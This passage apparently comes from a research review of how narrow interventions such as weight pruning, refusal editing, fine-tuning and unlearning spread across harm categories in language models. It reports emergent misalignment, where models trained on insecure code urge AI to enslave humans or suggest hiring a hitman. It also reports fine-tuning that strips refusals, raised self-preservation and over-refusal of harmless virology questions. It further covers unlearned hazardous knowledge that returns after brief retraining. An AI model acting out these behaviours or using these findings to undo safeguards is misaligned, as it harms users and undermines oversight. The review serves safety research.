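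These weights are apparently not the ones that produce answers to harmful requests. Pruning the weights behind those answers instead reduced emergent misalignment only in some cases, and by much less. Agreeing to write malware and volunteering bad medical advice therefore seem to depend on partly different mechanisms. There may be a shared mechanism within each of these kinds of misbehaviour, but the evidence doesn't support a single mechanism for all harmful behaviour.

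### Is there one mechanism for harm?

Orgad and colleagues conclude that many kinds of harmful answers depend on a shared mechanism. The pruning experiments support this, but the method may favour the conclusion because it spares every weight that matters for harmless tasks. Suppose malware answers depend on weights A and B, and hate speech depends on A and C. If B also matters for harmless code, and C for harmless writing about groups of people, the method would prune only A for either category. Pruning for malware would then suppress hate speech too, even though each category also depends on a weight that the other does not.

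The spillover would still be real, since A is shared in the example, but this would make harmful abilities look more unified than they are, and more separate from ordinary ones. One could test for it by relaxing the exclusion step and checking whether spillover between harm categories shrinks relative to the effect on the target.

The pruned models' answers are another reason for caution, because the model with the strongest apparent spillover, Qwen-14B, also produced the least coherent text. Pruned Llama responded to one request about identity theft with "not safe, legal, and healthy topic", and Qwen-14B responded to others by repeating the letter I. According to Orgad, Qwen-14B produced only gibberish on harmful requests in the category tests, so its harmfulness score was zero. Qwen-32B stayed more coherent and scored slightly higher.

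The breakdown is specific to harmful subjects. Qwen-14B's answers to trivia questions remained as coherent as before, so ordinary drift doesn't explain it. Still, being unable to form sentences about a subject is different from giving a safe answer, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety judgments of incoherent responses are unreliable. StrongREJECT is a sensible choice here because it scores gibberish as harmless, whereas a simple search for refusal phrases would count it as a harmful answer.

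Some of the effect may also come from refusals. In the talk, Orgad said that the researchers could not remove refusal completely without ruining the model, and that pruned Llama often fell back into long, looping attempts to refuse. Across models, larger reductions in harmful answers correlated with larger increases in refusal under the milder bypass (correlation 0.66). A shared refusal mechanism could therefore account for part of the spread between categories, particularly in Llama, but it explains Qwen's gibberish less convincingly.

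The size of the reduction also depends on the test. In Llama, the largest reduction under the stronger bypass was 97%, but this came from a sweep over many settings, on requests from the dataset used for pruning. On the separate test set, with the weights from the main experiment, the score fell by about half, from 0.67 to 0.35. After pruning, the Qwen models scored 0.13 (14 billion parameters) and 0.46 (32 billion). Pruning reduces harmful answers considerably, but some models still give many of them.

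Even a complete loss of harmful answers would show only that the pruned weights are necessary for producing them, not that they are sufficient. The weights might store something about harm, or they might help the model continue once it has started the kind of answer it learned to avoid. The financial-advice result fits the second possibility at least as well as the first. Strengthening the weights would be a useful test, because if they are sufficient, the model should become more harmful in every category. Orgad had not yet tried this at the time of the talk.

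The weights behind harmful answers are few but widely scattered, while refusal is concentrated in one part of the model. Orgad and colleagues searched for the shortest run of consecutive layers in which pruning worked as well as it did across the whole model. For refusal, five to seven layers were enough in each model, or 11% to 16% of the total. For harmful answers, Llama needed half its layers, and in the Qwen models even the best half was not enough.

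### Training against one category

An earlier experiment found narrower effects. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained models so that their activations during a harmful answer no longer resembled the original ones. For a given text, let $h$ be the activation in the original model and $h'$ the activation in the model being trained. The loss has two parts:

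$$\mathcal{L} = c_s \max(0, \cos(h', h)) + c_r \, \lVert h' - h \rVert$$

The first part applies to harmful answers and falls to zero once the new activation is perpendicular to the old one. The second applies to text the model should still handle normally, and penalises any change. The coefficient $c_r$ starts at zero and rises to equal $c_s$ at the end of training. Across ten tests, nearly all with refusal bypassed, the method reduced Llama-3-8B's average rate of harmful answers from 38.1% to 3.8%.

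To see how far this protection spreads, Zou and colleagues divided their training data into six harm categories, trained a separate model on each, and tested every model on all six. Each model was well protected in its own category. Its protection in other categories depended largely on how similar they were to its training data. Training on the broad category of harmful and illegal activities gave more protection in other categories than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime.

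Some of this transfer may come from overlapping prompts, since a broad category can contain requests that also belong to a narrower one. But in their pruning study, Orgad and colleagues removed such prompts and still found spillover between distant categories.

Strengthening refusal for one category can have much broader effects. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) describes a method that edits a limited set of a model's weights to make it refuse a chosen kind of request. Five edited versions of Gemma-3-4B, each aimed at a different category, refused harmful requests at these rates:

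| Category tested | Original | Target: crime | Target: hate | Target: health | Target: legal | Target: sexual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 63.9% | 92.8% | 85.0% | 93.9% | 85.6% | 92.2% |
| Hate | 78.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 96.0% | 90.0% | 100.0% |
| Health | 10.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| Legal | 40.0% | 100.0% | 70.0% | 100.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Sexual | 55.0% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

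Averaged over the five categories, refusals rose by 35.0 points when the category was the target and by 35.5 points when it was not, so on this measure the edits were not selective. The edit aimed at health raised refusals in the health category less than the edit aimed at sexual content did. The health and legal rates are all multiples of ten, so they probably come from only a few prompts, but results were similar on a second version of the test sets, with average increases of 29.7 points for targeted categories and 28.1 for untargeted ones.

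The larger Gemma-2-9B already refused 88.6% of harmful requests before any edit, which leaves little room to detect a difference between categories. The comparison also covers only harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether Gemma-3-4B became better at refusing harmful requests or more likely to refuse any request. A shared gate would produce either pattern, depending on how close harmless requests were to the threshold.

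Refusal training can also stay narrow. In an experiment in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models learned from 256 harmful requests, each paired with an explanation of why the request is a problem. The researchers made five versions of the training data, one for each of the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". In each version, they added an explicit refusal to the roughly 51 answers whose requests contained that word. They then tested the models on 250 harmless questions, 50 containing each word.

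Models complied less often with harmless questions that contained the chosen word, while their responses to the other questions remained largely unchanged. Developers wouldn't want a model to refuse because of a single word, but the result shows that refusal doesn't have to spread to other questions. The models probably learned this behavior because about four-fifths of the training examples paired a harmful request that lacked the chosen word with an answer that lacked the refusal statement, so the word was the best available guide to when to refuse.

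*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reports an intermediate result for agents that can gain by exceeding their permissions. Training an agent to respect its limits on one task eliminated violations on that task (0 of 48 attempts). On a different task left out of the training, the agent committed violations in 27.4% of 62 runs, compared with 45.2% of 62 runs for an agent trained only to do the first task well. It also did more legitimate work on the new task when its permissions allowed it, so the improvement wasn't just reluctance to act. The two tasks involved much the same kind of misconduct, so they don't represent different harm categories.

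### Why pruning and training may disagree

Orgad and colleagues and Zou and colleagues both used 8-billion-parameter chat models from Llama 3 generations, so differences between the models are unlikely to explain much of the contrast in their results. Their methods differ more. Pruning can only delete what is already in the model, so if two categories depend on the same important weights, deleting those weights affects both. Training can add a condition such as "only for malware", which pruning cannot do. In the earlier example with weights A, B and C, training against malware could change B, or change how the model responds to malware while leaving A almost untouched.

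Whether training produces such a narrow solution depends on the examples. If the data contain only malware requests and harmless ones, refusing everything harmful fits them as well as refusing only malware. Adding harmful requests from other categories, paired with the model's usual answers, would rule out the broad solution. This may be why the keyword experiment had such narrow effects. Developers would rarely want to train a model to keep answering harmful requests, but they could instead use borderline requests they want it to answer, such as medical questions for the hospital chatbot in the first section.

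What the intervention suppresses also matters. The training results fit the gradient account's prediction that the effects of penalising harmful text would spread less than those of teaching refusals. Zou and colleagues changed how models process harmful answers, and protection depended on how close the categories were. The edits in *C-ΔΘ* strengthened refusal, and refusals rose everywhere. This support is weak because there is only one study of each kind, and the two used different models and tests.

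The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks, because Zou and colleagues did find transfer between categories, and a stronger intervention might have produced more. A fair comparison would prune one copy of a model and train another, using the same filtered categories, until harmful answers in the target category fell equally in both. If pruning still caused more spillover, the likely reason would be that training can learn narrow conditions. If spillover was equal, the two methods would have differed only in strength.

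## Fine-tuning that weakens one safeguard or shifts one trait

Companies that adapt a chat model to their needs often train it further on examples from a single subject. This fine-tuning can weaken refusals on other subjects. It can also change the model's character more broadly, so that the model gives malicious advice to people who asked for nothing harmful. The harmfulness of the training examples does not reliably predict how far either effect spreads.

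### Removing refusals in one category

Mushtaq and colleagues trained a Mistral model and a Qwen model, each with 7 billion parameters, to stop refusing requests in one category. They did this once for cybersecurity and once for physical safety, and chose versions that had lost less than three percentage points of accuracy on general-knowledge questions. The table gives refusal rates in percent for all seven categories.

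| Category tested | Mistral: original | Mistral: cybersecurity targeted | Mistral: physical safety targeted | Qwen: original | Qwen: cybersecurity targeted | Qwen: physical safety targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 93.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| Physical safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 | 98.0 | 91.0 | 18.3 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 71.0 |
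| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 100.0 | 94.5 | 62.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 33.3 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 35.0 | 24.6 | 7.0 |

Targeting cybersecurity in Mistral lowered refusals on physical safety from 94% to 64% but barely changed refusals on toxicity and bias. Targeting physical safety lowered refusals on bias from 96.5% to 39.5%, and also lowered cybersecurity refusals, as described in the first section. The average refusal rate across the six categories outside the target fell by 6 points in Mistral and 4 in Qwen after the cybersecurity intervention, and by 29 and 32 points after the physical-safety intervention.

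In Mistral, the physical-safety and cybersecurity interventions each lowered refusals in their own category by about 60 points and used a little over 600 prompts, so the physical-safety intervention wasn't simply stronger. The researchers didn't train a comparison model on harmless data, but the cybersecurity run partly serves as a control because a similar amount of unlearning left toxicity and bias almost unchanged.

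The comparison is less clean in Qwen because the two interventions differ in method as well as in category. For cybersecurity, the researchers trained only a small add-on to the model's weights. When they tried this for physical safety, Qwen began to express its refusals as computer code. Asked whether to walk off the side of an apartment block, it wrote a function that returned "False". The researchers therefore retrained all of Qwen's weights for physical safety.

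The bias scores suggest that more than refusal changed, since they measure whether an answer was biased. One user described a Buddhist friend and a Muslim friend and asked which was a religious extremist. The original Qwen model answered that the description didn't support calling either an extremist. After the physical-safety intervention, it answered that the Muslim friend might be the stricter one. Reduced refusal doesn't obviously explain this answer.

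Mushtaq and colleagues then repeated the physical-safety training with a retain set that combined refusals from the other categories with ordinary harmless examples. Mistral's refusal rate on cybersecurity recovered completely, to 69.5%, but its bias score reached only 56.5%. Qwen recovered to 55% on cybersecurity and 70% on bias. The retain set worked better with a comparison method that trained the model directly on compliant answers. With that method, Mistral refused 99% of cybersecurity requests and scored 96% on bias, while refusing only 28% of physical-safety requests.

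So a model can learn to comply in one category and refuse in the others if its training includes examples of both, as the previous section suggested. But the retain set covered the same categories as the tests, so the result doesn't show what would happen to a category that the developer forgot to include.

### Does overlap predict the damage?

In Mistral, spillover followed how similar the categories were before training. To measure this similarity, Mushtaq and colleagues took activations from the ends of 200 prompts in each category, subtracted their average and found the direction along which the results varied most. They then compared the directions for cybersecurity and physical safety with the activations for prompts in other categories.

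The evidence that overlap predicts the damage is thin. The researchers tested only two interventions. They measured overlap at one layer, the fifth, because earlier work suggested that the processing that determines refusal begins around there. They describe the similarities only for Mistral. In Qwen, the cybersecurity intervention reduced refusals most for sensitive content, by 10 points, compared with 7 for physical safety, the category closest to cybersecurity in Mistral. The directions are also hard to interpret. The one for cybersecurity is the direction along which cybersecurity prompts vary most, and those differences may have little to do with what makes the prompts harmful.

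The breadth of the categories could explain the pattern equally well. The cybersecurity prompts all came from one benchmark, and only some concerned the abuse of code interpreters. The physical-safety prompts came from several general safety benchmarks and could easily include requests about weapons, violence or medical harm. A direction computed from such a mixture would resemble many categories, and training on the mixture would affect many of them, even if the overlap inside the model had no effect of its own.

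To separate the two explanations, researchers could train on equally varied prompts from several equally narrow categories, then check whether pairs of categories with more overlap showed more spillover. Seven categories would give 42 ordered pairs, instead of the 12 in this experiment.

### Emergent misalignment

The previous section described how pruning reduced emergent misalignment, the best-known example of narrow training with broad effects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no mention of the flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

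The model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. It said that AI should enslave humans, and suggested that a user who was tired of her husband could hire a hitman. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1.

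Betley and colleagues ran three comparisons to find out which part of the training mattered:

- They trained a model on secure code.
- They trained one on the same insecure code, but with users who explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class.
- They trained one to comply with harmful requests.

None of these models showed the same misalignment. The second comparison is the most informative because the code was identical. It suggests that the model learned something about the intention behind the answers, since supplying flawed code is malicious when the recipient isn't told about the flaws, but not when it is for a class.

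The third comparison shows that losing refusals and acquiring a malicious character are different changes. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused explicitly harmful requests, and the model trained to comply with such requests didn't volunteer harmful advice. Mushtaq and colleagues call their result emergent misalignment, but most of what they measured was lost refusals. The biased answers are closer to what Betley and colleagues found.

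Models gave more misaligned answers when the researchers asked them to reply in Python or another format resembling the training data. The effect doesn't require safety training. A Qwen coding model that had never had chat training also became misaligned, although the researchers had to embed the questions in a programming task because the model answered everything with code. In Orgad and colleagues' account of harmful answers, by contrast, safety training brings the shared weights together.

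### A shared persona

Betley and colleagues suggest that the same internal features may drive many kinds of harmful behaviour, so strengthening one such behaviour by training on insecure code would affect the others. Much of the later work describes these features as a persona, a character that the model can imitate because its training data includes text by or about such people. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compares sparse autoencoder features before and after fine-tuning. Only 7% to 27% of the features changed. Those that became stronger in every model included features for sarcasm, manipulation, roleplay and attempts to get around a model's restrictions.

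*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides causal evidence. It finds a small set of directions that exist in the model before fine-tuning and are shared across four unrelated training topics. Removing these directions from the activations throughout training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model with no harmful training produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

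The same paper tests whether shared gradients could be responsible. If they were, removing the shared directions from the weight updates should also have reduced the misalignment, but the rate stayed at 26.6%. The misalignment seems to depend on whether the model can use the persona while it learns, not on whether individual updates point towards it.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the activations a question produces before narrow training help predict how aligned the model's answer will be afterward. Training and test questions with more overlapping activations also tended to change in more similar ways. This supports overlap better than a comparison of seven categories does, but it is still a correlation.

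However, the persona may not be a single direction. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, computed separate directions for misalignment caused by insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of extreme sports. They first rescaled the activations to vary equally in every direction, because a few high-variance directions can otherwise make unrelated vectors look alike. After rescaling, the code and medical directions had a cosine similarity of 0.27, and the other five pairs had similarities between 0.03 and 0.12. Rescaling lowered the similarity between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04.

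Removing directions gave similar results. When Drake and Eberstadt ablated the medical direction in a model trained on bad medical advice, misaligned answers fell from 21% to 10%. Ablating the code direction didn't reduce them. These results could fit a shared set of directions if each kind of training uses a different mixture of them, but they make it unlikely that one direction accounts for all the misalignment.

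### Why the training method matters

Drake and Eberstadt trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same insecure code both with full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, and with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. The add-on's rank limits how many independent changes it can make to each weight matrix. After LoRA, 3.4% of all answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning, which is about the same as after training on secure code.

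In a separate series of LoRA runs, the misalignment rate fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64, which has more adjustable weights. Drake and Eberstadt think a small add-on can't easily store a narrow skill like writing insecure code, so training strengthens an existing persona that produces such code. They think a model with more adjustable weights can learn the skill directly. They found no such trend in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions, where misalignment was rare at every rank, so the result may be specific to this model.

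Full fine-tuning isn't always safer. Models fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers about 22% of the time. The researchers then rated how explicit the harm was in four datasets and fully fine-tuned models on each, to test whether more obviously harmful training data causes more misalignment.

| Training data | Explicitness of the harm | Misaligned answers after full fine-tuning |
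|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% |
| Encouragement of extreme sports | 66.1 | 6.4% |

The most explicit data caused less than a third as much misalignment as the medical advice. Exactly how misalignment varies with explicitness is uncertain, because there were only four datasets with one training run each, and the datasets differ in many ways besides explicitness. But the results show that more openly harmful training data does not always make a model more misaligned.

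Surprisingly, steering a smaller Qwen model away from the persona while it trained on bad medical advice roughly doubled its misalignment, from 24% to 50%, in each of three training runs. Steering in random directions didn't increase it. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the model compensates for the steering by strengthening the persona, and that the excess remains once the steering stops.

This seems to contradict the experiment in which removing the shared directions prevented misalignment. Steering subtracts a fixed amount, which training can offset, while removal cancels anything the model adds along those directions. If this difference explains the results, two methods that aim to suppress the same representation during training can have opposite effects.

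### Uneven spread

The eight questions used by Betley and colleagues give a single rate, which can hide large differences between behaviours. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, flattery and help with chemical or biological weapons. For each training set, it removed test questions on the same subject. For 12 of the datasets, it also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers, and these controls hardly changed.

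The paper reports each change as a fraction of how much worse the behaviour could have become. A model that deceived in 60% of cases before training and 80% afterwards would score 0.5, because its deception rate rose by 20 of the 40 points possible. Average scores across the behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Gemma-4-31B, another recent model, scored 0.08.

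Fine-tuning raised some behaviours much more than others. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.43 on deception and at most 0.07 on any other behaviour. However, small increases in deception look large on this scale because models already scored as deceptive in 46% to 70% of cases before training. Ministral scored 0.73 on making up facts and 0.18 on weapons. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight standard questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour. A single persona that raised every kind of misbehaviour equally wouldn't produce this pattern.

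The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B doesn't necessarily mean that newer models resist narrow training, because the experiment used LoRA, which could change only part of this model due to its unusual architecture. Each combination of model and dataset also had just one training run. Ministral's general abilities fell by almost seven points, so some of its apparent misalignment may reflect lost competence.

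### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. Chat models refuse some harmless requests, and a developer might reasonably want to train them to answer those. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 1,000 harmless requests paired with ordinary helpful answers. They had rewritten the requests to make the models more likely to refuse them before fine-tuning. A safety classifier flagged none of the training data as harmful, but the models also became less likely to refuse harmful requests.

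A language-model judge scored their answers to a standard set of harmful requests from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, explicit help.

| Model | Trained on ordinary harmless data | Trained against initial refusals | Trained on harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.04 | 2.56 | 4.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.13 | 2.82 | 4.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.00 | 2.08 | 4.59 |

This training did not cause a general breakdown in the models. Llama-3.1-8B refused 3.5% of a separate set of ordinary requests afterward, compared with 3.0% before. The researchers didn't check the quality of its answers, so it may have been damaged in other ways. The ordinary harmless data provide a control that many fine-tuning experiments lack, and they show that fine-tuning itself had little effect on these refusals.

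Wang and colleagues call this safety offset learning. Training a model on a request it refuses, whether harmful or harmless, teaches it to replace a refusal with an answer. This fits the gradient account from the second section, in which training on one prompt affects another if both involve similar errors in the model's output. It also fits a shared gate, since training would raise the threshold for refusing any request.

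Whether the compliance learned in fine-tuning extends to other harmful requests depends on what else the model can learn from the examples. The researchers made two versions of the training data that Llama-3.1-8B initially refused at similar rates, 91% and 94%. The model complied with 69% of harmful requests after training on the first version and 5% after training on the second. The second version contained a consistent surface cue, so the model could learn to disregard the cue without changing how it treated other requests. The compliance figures come from one training run each and count any answer without a refusal phrase as compliance, but a 64-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

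The cue may also help explain why the effects of cybersecurity training spread so little in Mushtaq and colleagues' experiments. The cybersecurity prompts all came from one benchmark and may have been similar enough for a model to learn an exception for them. The physical-safety prompts came from several benchmarks and were probably too varied for a model to do the same.

Wang and colleagues also looked for the shared lesson in the weights by comparing how training had changed one type of weight matrix. Overall, the changes from their training resembled those from ordinary harmless training (a cosine of 0.62) much more than those from harmful training (0.14). In the 5% of weights where their training differed most from ordinary training, its changes had a cosine of 0.13 with those from harmful training, compared with 0.04 for ordinary training. A second harmful dataset gave an even smaller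 gap, 0.23 against 0.20. If there is a shared component, it is a small part of what changed.

### Predicting changes across 24 traits

People find such side effects hard to predict. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to build thousands of ordinary-looking datasets that change a model's behaviour outside the datasets' subject matter. They showed researchers examples from 64 of these datasets and asked which of two behaviours each would cause. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a frontier language model.

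Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, looked for general rules. They chose 24 traits, such as cooperation, narcissism, appetite for risk and willingness to help with harm. They then strengthened one trait at a time and measured all the others. They worked with Qwen3.5-9B, the version of that model without chat training, and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, and used four methods:

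- an instruction to show the trait
- eight examples of it in the prompt
- supervised fine-tuning on 50 example answers
- reinforcement learning, with a judge's score for the trait as the reward

Not every method suited every model, and Hunter and colleagues left out runs that failed to strengthen the intended trait. In the remaining 237 runs, the other traits changed a median of 0.27 times as much as the target trait. This ratio was similar for every method. Runs that changed the target more also tended to change the other traits more.

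They then tested several ways of predicting the side effects of supervised fine-tuning. The table gives the rank correlation between each prediction and the measured changes.

| Basis for the prediction | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Average effect of fine-tuning the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
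| Reinforcement learning on the same model | 0.42 |
| Best forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The effect in the opposite direction (symmetry) | 0.18 |

The striking agreement between models could come from their shared training data rather than from similar internal geometry. All three models trained on the same 50 answers for each trait, so if the answers meant to show cooperation also sounded stern, every model could have learned to be stern. Hunter and colleagues tried to filter out answers that mixed traits, but acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of the data from those of the model.

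Training for some helpful-sounding traits had harmful side effects. Training for cooperation made all three models more willing to help with requests to harm, sabotage or take revenge on someone. The average increase was 0.84, measured in units of the typical spread between scores on individual prompts, after a transformation that stretches both ends of the judge's scale. The same training also made the models more punitive (+0.62), less agreeable (−0.52) and less caring towards the user (−0.52). Training a model to claim that it was sentient raised its self-preservation tendency by 1.10.

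These are among the largest effects in a table of well over a thousand entries, each from a single training run. Some of the largest values in such a table will be large partly by chance. Agreement between three models makes it unlikely that the effect of cooperation is pure noise, but a second set of runs would probably show a smaller effect.

### Drift

Part of this effect may be unrelated to cooperation. Hunter and colleagues define drift as the change in a trait that fine-tuning causes whatever its target, and they measure it by averaging over all the runs that targeted some other trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, the average run raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.56, so drift may account for much of the 0.84 for cooperation. The average run also lowered the model's care for the user by 0.99 and raised its tendency to claim sentience by 0.72.

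Fine-tuning moved Qwen3.5-9B back towards the version without chat training. Across the 24 traits, the drift had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the difference between that version and the finished model. This suggests that almost any fine-tuning undoes some of the character that chat training created. Drake and Eberstadt found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5, where every fine-tuned chat model moved back towards the version without chat training, whether it was trained on secure or insecure code. Only some of those models became misaligned, so this kind of drift isn't enough to cause emergent misalignment.

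As a stricter control, Hunter and colleagues trained each model on three neutral datasets, which resembled the others but targeted no trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, this shifted traits only about half as much as training for another trait typically did, and raised compliance with harmful requests by just 0.15. The pattern of shifts correlated only moderately with drift (0.46). So fine-tuning in general doesn't fully explain drift. Some of it may come from features that all the trait datasets share, such as unusually forceful answers.

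The model that writes the training answers may be another source of spillover. In an earlier experiment, the researchers trained three copies of a Llama model, each on neutral answers written by a different model. Two copies clearly moved towards the character of the model that wrote their data, and the third showed no clear pattern. Two studies of the same trait could therefore report different spillover because they used different models to write their examples.

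### What asymmetry means for cosines

In supervised fine-tuning, the effect of training one trait on a second barely predicted the effect of training the second on the first, with a correlation of 0.18. For example, training for spitefulness raised power-seeking by 0.43, but training for power-seeking raised spitefulness by only 0.12. Training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, while training for narcissism left honesty and humility almost unchanged. These differences suggest that the cosine between two trait directions doesn't fully determine spillover, since the cosine is the same whichever trait is trained.

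Mushtaq and colleagues found a similar imbalance between refusals in Mistral. Targeting physical safety cost 57 points on cybersecurity, while the reverse cost 30.

These results count against a pure cosine account, but drift could produce much of the asymmetry. Let $t_{AB}$ be the part of the spillover that depends on both traits, and let $d_B$ be the drift in trait $B$. The measured spillover from $A$ to $B$ is then

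$$S(A \to B) = t_{AB} + d_B$$

Suppose $t_{AB}$ is 0.2 in both directions, consistent with the symmetry a cosine account predicts, and that drift is 0.6 for compliance and −0.1 for cooperation. Training for cooperation would raise compliance by 0.8, but training for compliance would raise cooperation by only 0.1. The measured effects differ greatly even though the part specific to the pair is symmetric. Noise from single runs and differences in how strongly each run changed its target would weaken the symmetry further. A fair test of the cosine account would require repeating the runs and subtracting drift before comparing the effects.

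The training method matters here too. The reverse effect predicted spillover much better under reinforcement learning, with a correlation of 0.56. The original models' cosines were the same for both methods, so they can't explain why spillover was fairly symmetric only under reinforcement learning.

Drift also distorts cosines measured after training. Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned an older Qwen model on each of 24 traits separately and measured how its activations on neutral prompts shifted. All 276 cosines between these shifts were positive (0.09 to 0.84), even for traits that should be opposites, such as caring about people and acquiring resources. About half the length of each shift lay along one direction common to all the fine-tuned models. After the researchers removed that direction, pairs of traits that changed behaviour in opposite ways had activation shifts no more opposed than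 those of random pairs. A high cosine between the shifts of two fine-tuned models may therefore show only that both were fine-tuned, much as a shared set of harmless prompts can make two unrelated harm directions look similar.

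## Unlearning a body of knowledge

Unlearning a body of knowledge is meant to remove a model's ability to answer questions about it, whereas refusal training and the fine-tuning in the previous section change whether and how the model answers. If unlearning succeeded, the model's attempts to answer would fail even after someone bypassed its refusals.

Researchers therefore test knowledge directly. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published 4,157 multiple-choice questions on knowledge close to what an attacker would need in biology, cybersecurity or chemistry. Each question has four options, so a model without the knowledge should score about 25%. Refusal rates can't replace this test because a model can refuse to give information it has learned. In *SoSBench* (2025), Jiang, Ma and colleagues gave 26 models harmful science requests and found that most of the harmless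 responses were due to safety training and only a few to missing knowledge.

In unlearning, spillover means losing knowledge that wasn't targeted. A model that unlearns hazardous biology might also lose ordinary medicine, which would be harmful, or knowledge of chemical weapons, which might be beneficial. But knowledge that seems lost may still be in the model. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which unlearning lowered a model's score on hazardous biology from 64.4% to 29.9%, and fine-tuning on just five examples from the retain set raised it back to 62.4%.

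### How RMU works

That experiment used representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a method that Li and colleagues introduced with their benchmark and that is still among the most widely used. It trains one copy of the model and keeps the original for comparison:

1. Choose a layer, draw a random vector $u$ of length one, and multiply it by a constant $c$.
2. Run forget text through the copy, and penalise the distance between each token's activation at that layer and $c\,u$.
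3. Run retain text through both models, and penalise any difference between their activations.
4. Adjust the weights of that layer and the two before it to reduce the total penalty, then repeat with new text.

With $h$ for activations in the original model and $h'$ for those in the copy, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h'(x_{\text{forget}}) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \lVert h'(x_{\text{retain}}) - h(x_{\text{retain}}) \rVert^2$$

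where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the method protects the retain text. If training succeeds, every token of a biology paper produces nearly the same activation, and later layers can't tell which virus or protein the paper is about. This removes more than it has to. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) proposes a gentler method that removes only the information in the activations that helps to predict the next token.

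According to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), RMU draws each entry of its random vector between 0 and 1. No entry is negative, so two such vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. A developer who draws one vector for biology and another for cybersecurity will therefore still push the model's activations for both subjects in similar directions.

### What the retain set protects

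The loss is not computed on text outside the forget and retain sets. Suppose a layer receives the numbers (1, 0, 0) for history, (1, 2, 0) for biology and (1, 1, 1) for medicine, and that history is the retain set and biology the forget set. Training can add a change proportional to the second number. History then stays the same and the retain penalty is zero, but medicine moves half as far as biology. Adding medicine to the retain set would prevent this, because the change could instead be proportional to the second number minus the third, which is zero for both history and medicine.

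Li and colleagues saw this kind of damage with an early version of their method, which pushed activations in a direction meant to represent a novice's knowledge rather than a random direction. They unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity together in Zephyr-7B, with general Wikipedia text as the retain set. Accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity questions, but only from 58.5% to 57.0% on MMLU, the general-knowledge test. Within MMLU, the model largely kept its accuracy in college biology and college computer science, but not in introductory virology and computer security, the two subjects closest to the targets.

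One remedy is to put harmless virology in the retain set, but Li and colleagues, who had collected such texts, got better results without them because training on them tended to bring back the knowledge they were trying to remove. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) suggests a different problem with general text, which differs from the forget set in many ways besides its subject. A model can use these differences to lower the loss without forgetting what it should. For instance, it might scramble anything that reads like a research paper. The paper therefore uses question-and-answer versions of both sets.

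Refusal training has the same problem with topics close to the target. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) trained a model to refuse hazardous biology questions, and the model also refused the harmless virology questions that most resembled them. Its refusals became more selective when the researchers also trained it to answer the hazardous questions whenever a special token was present. They think the model then bases its refusal on the answer it would have given.

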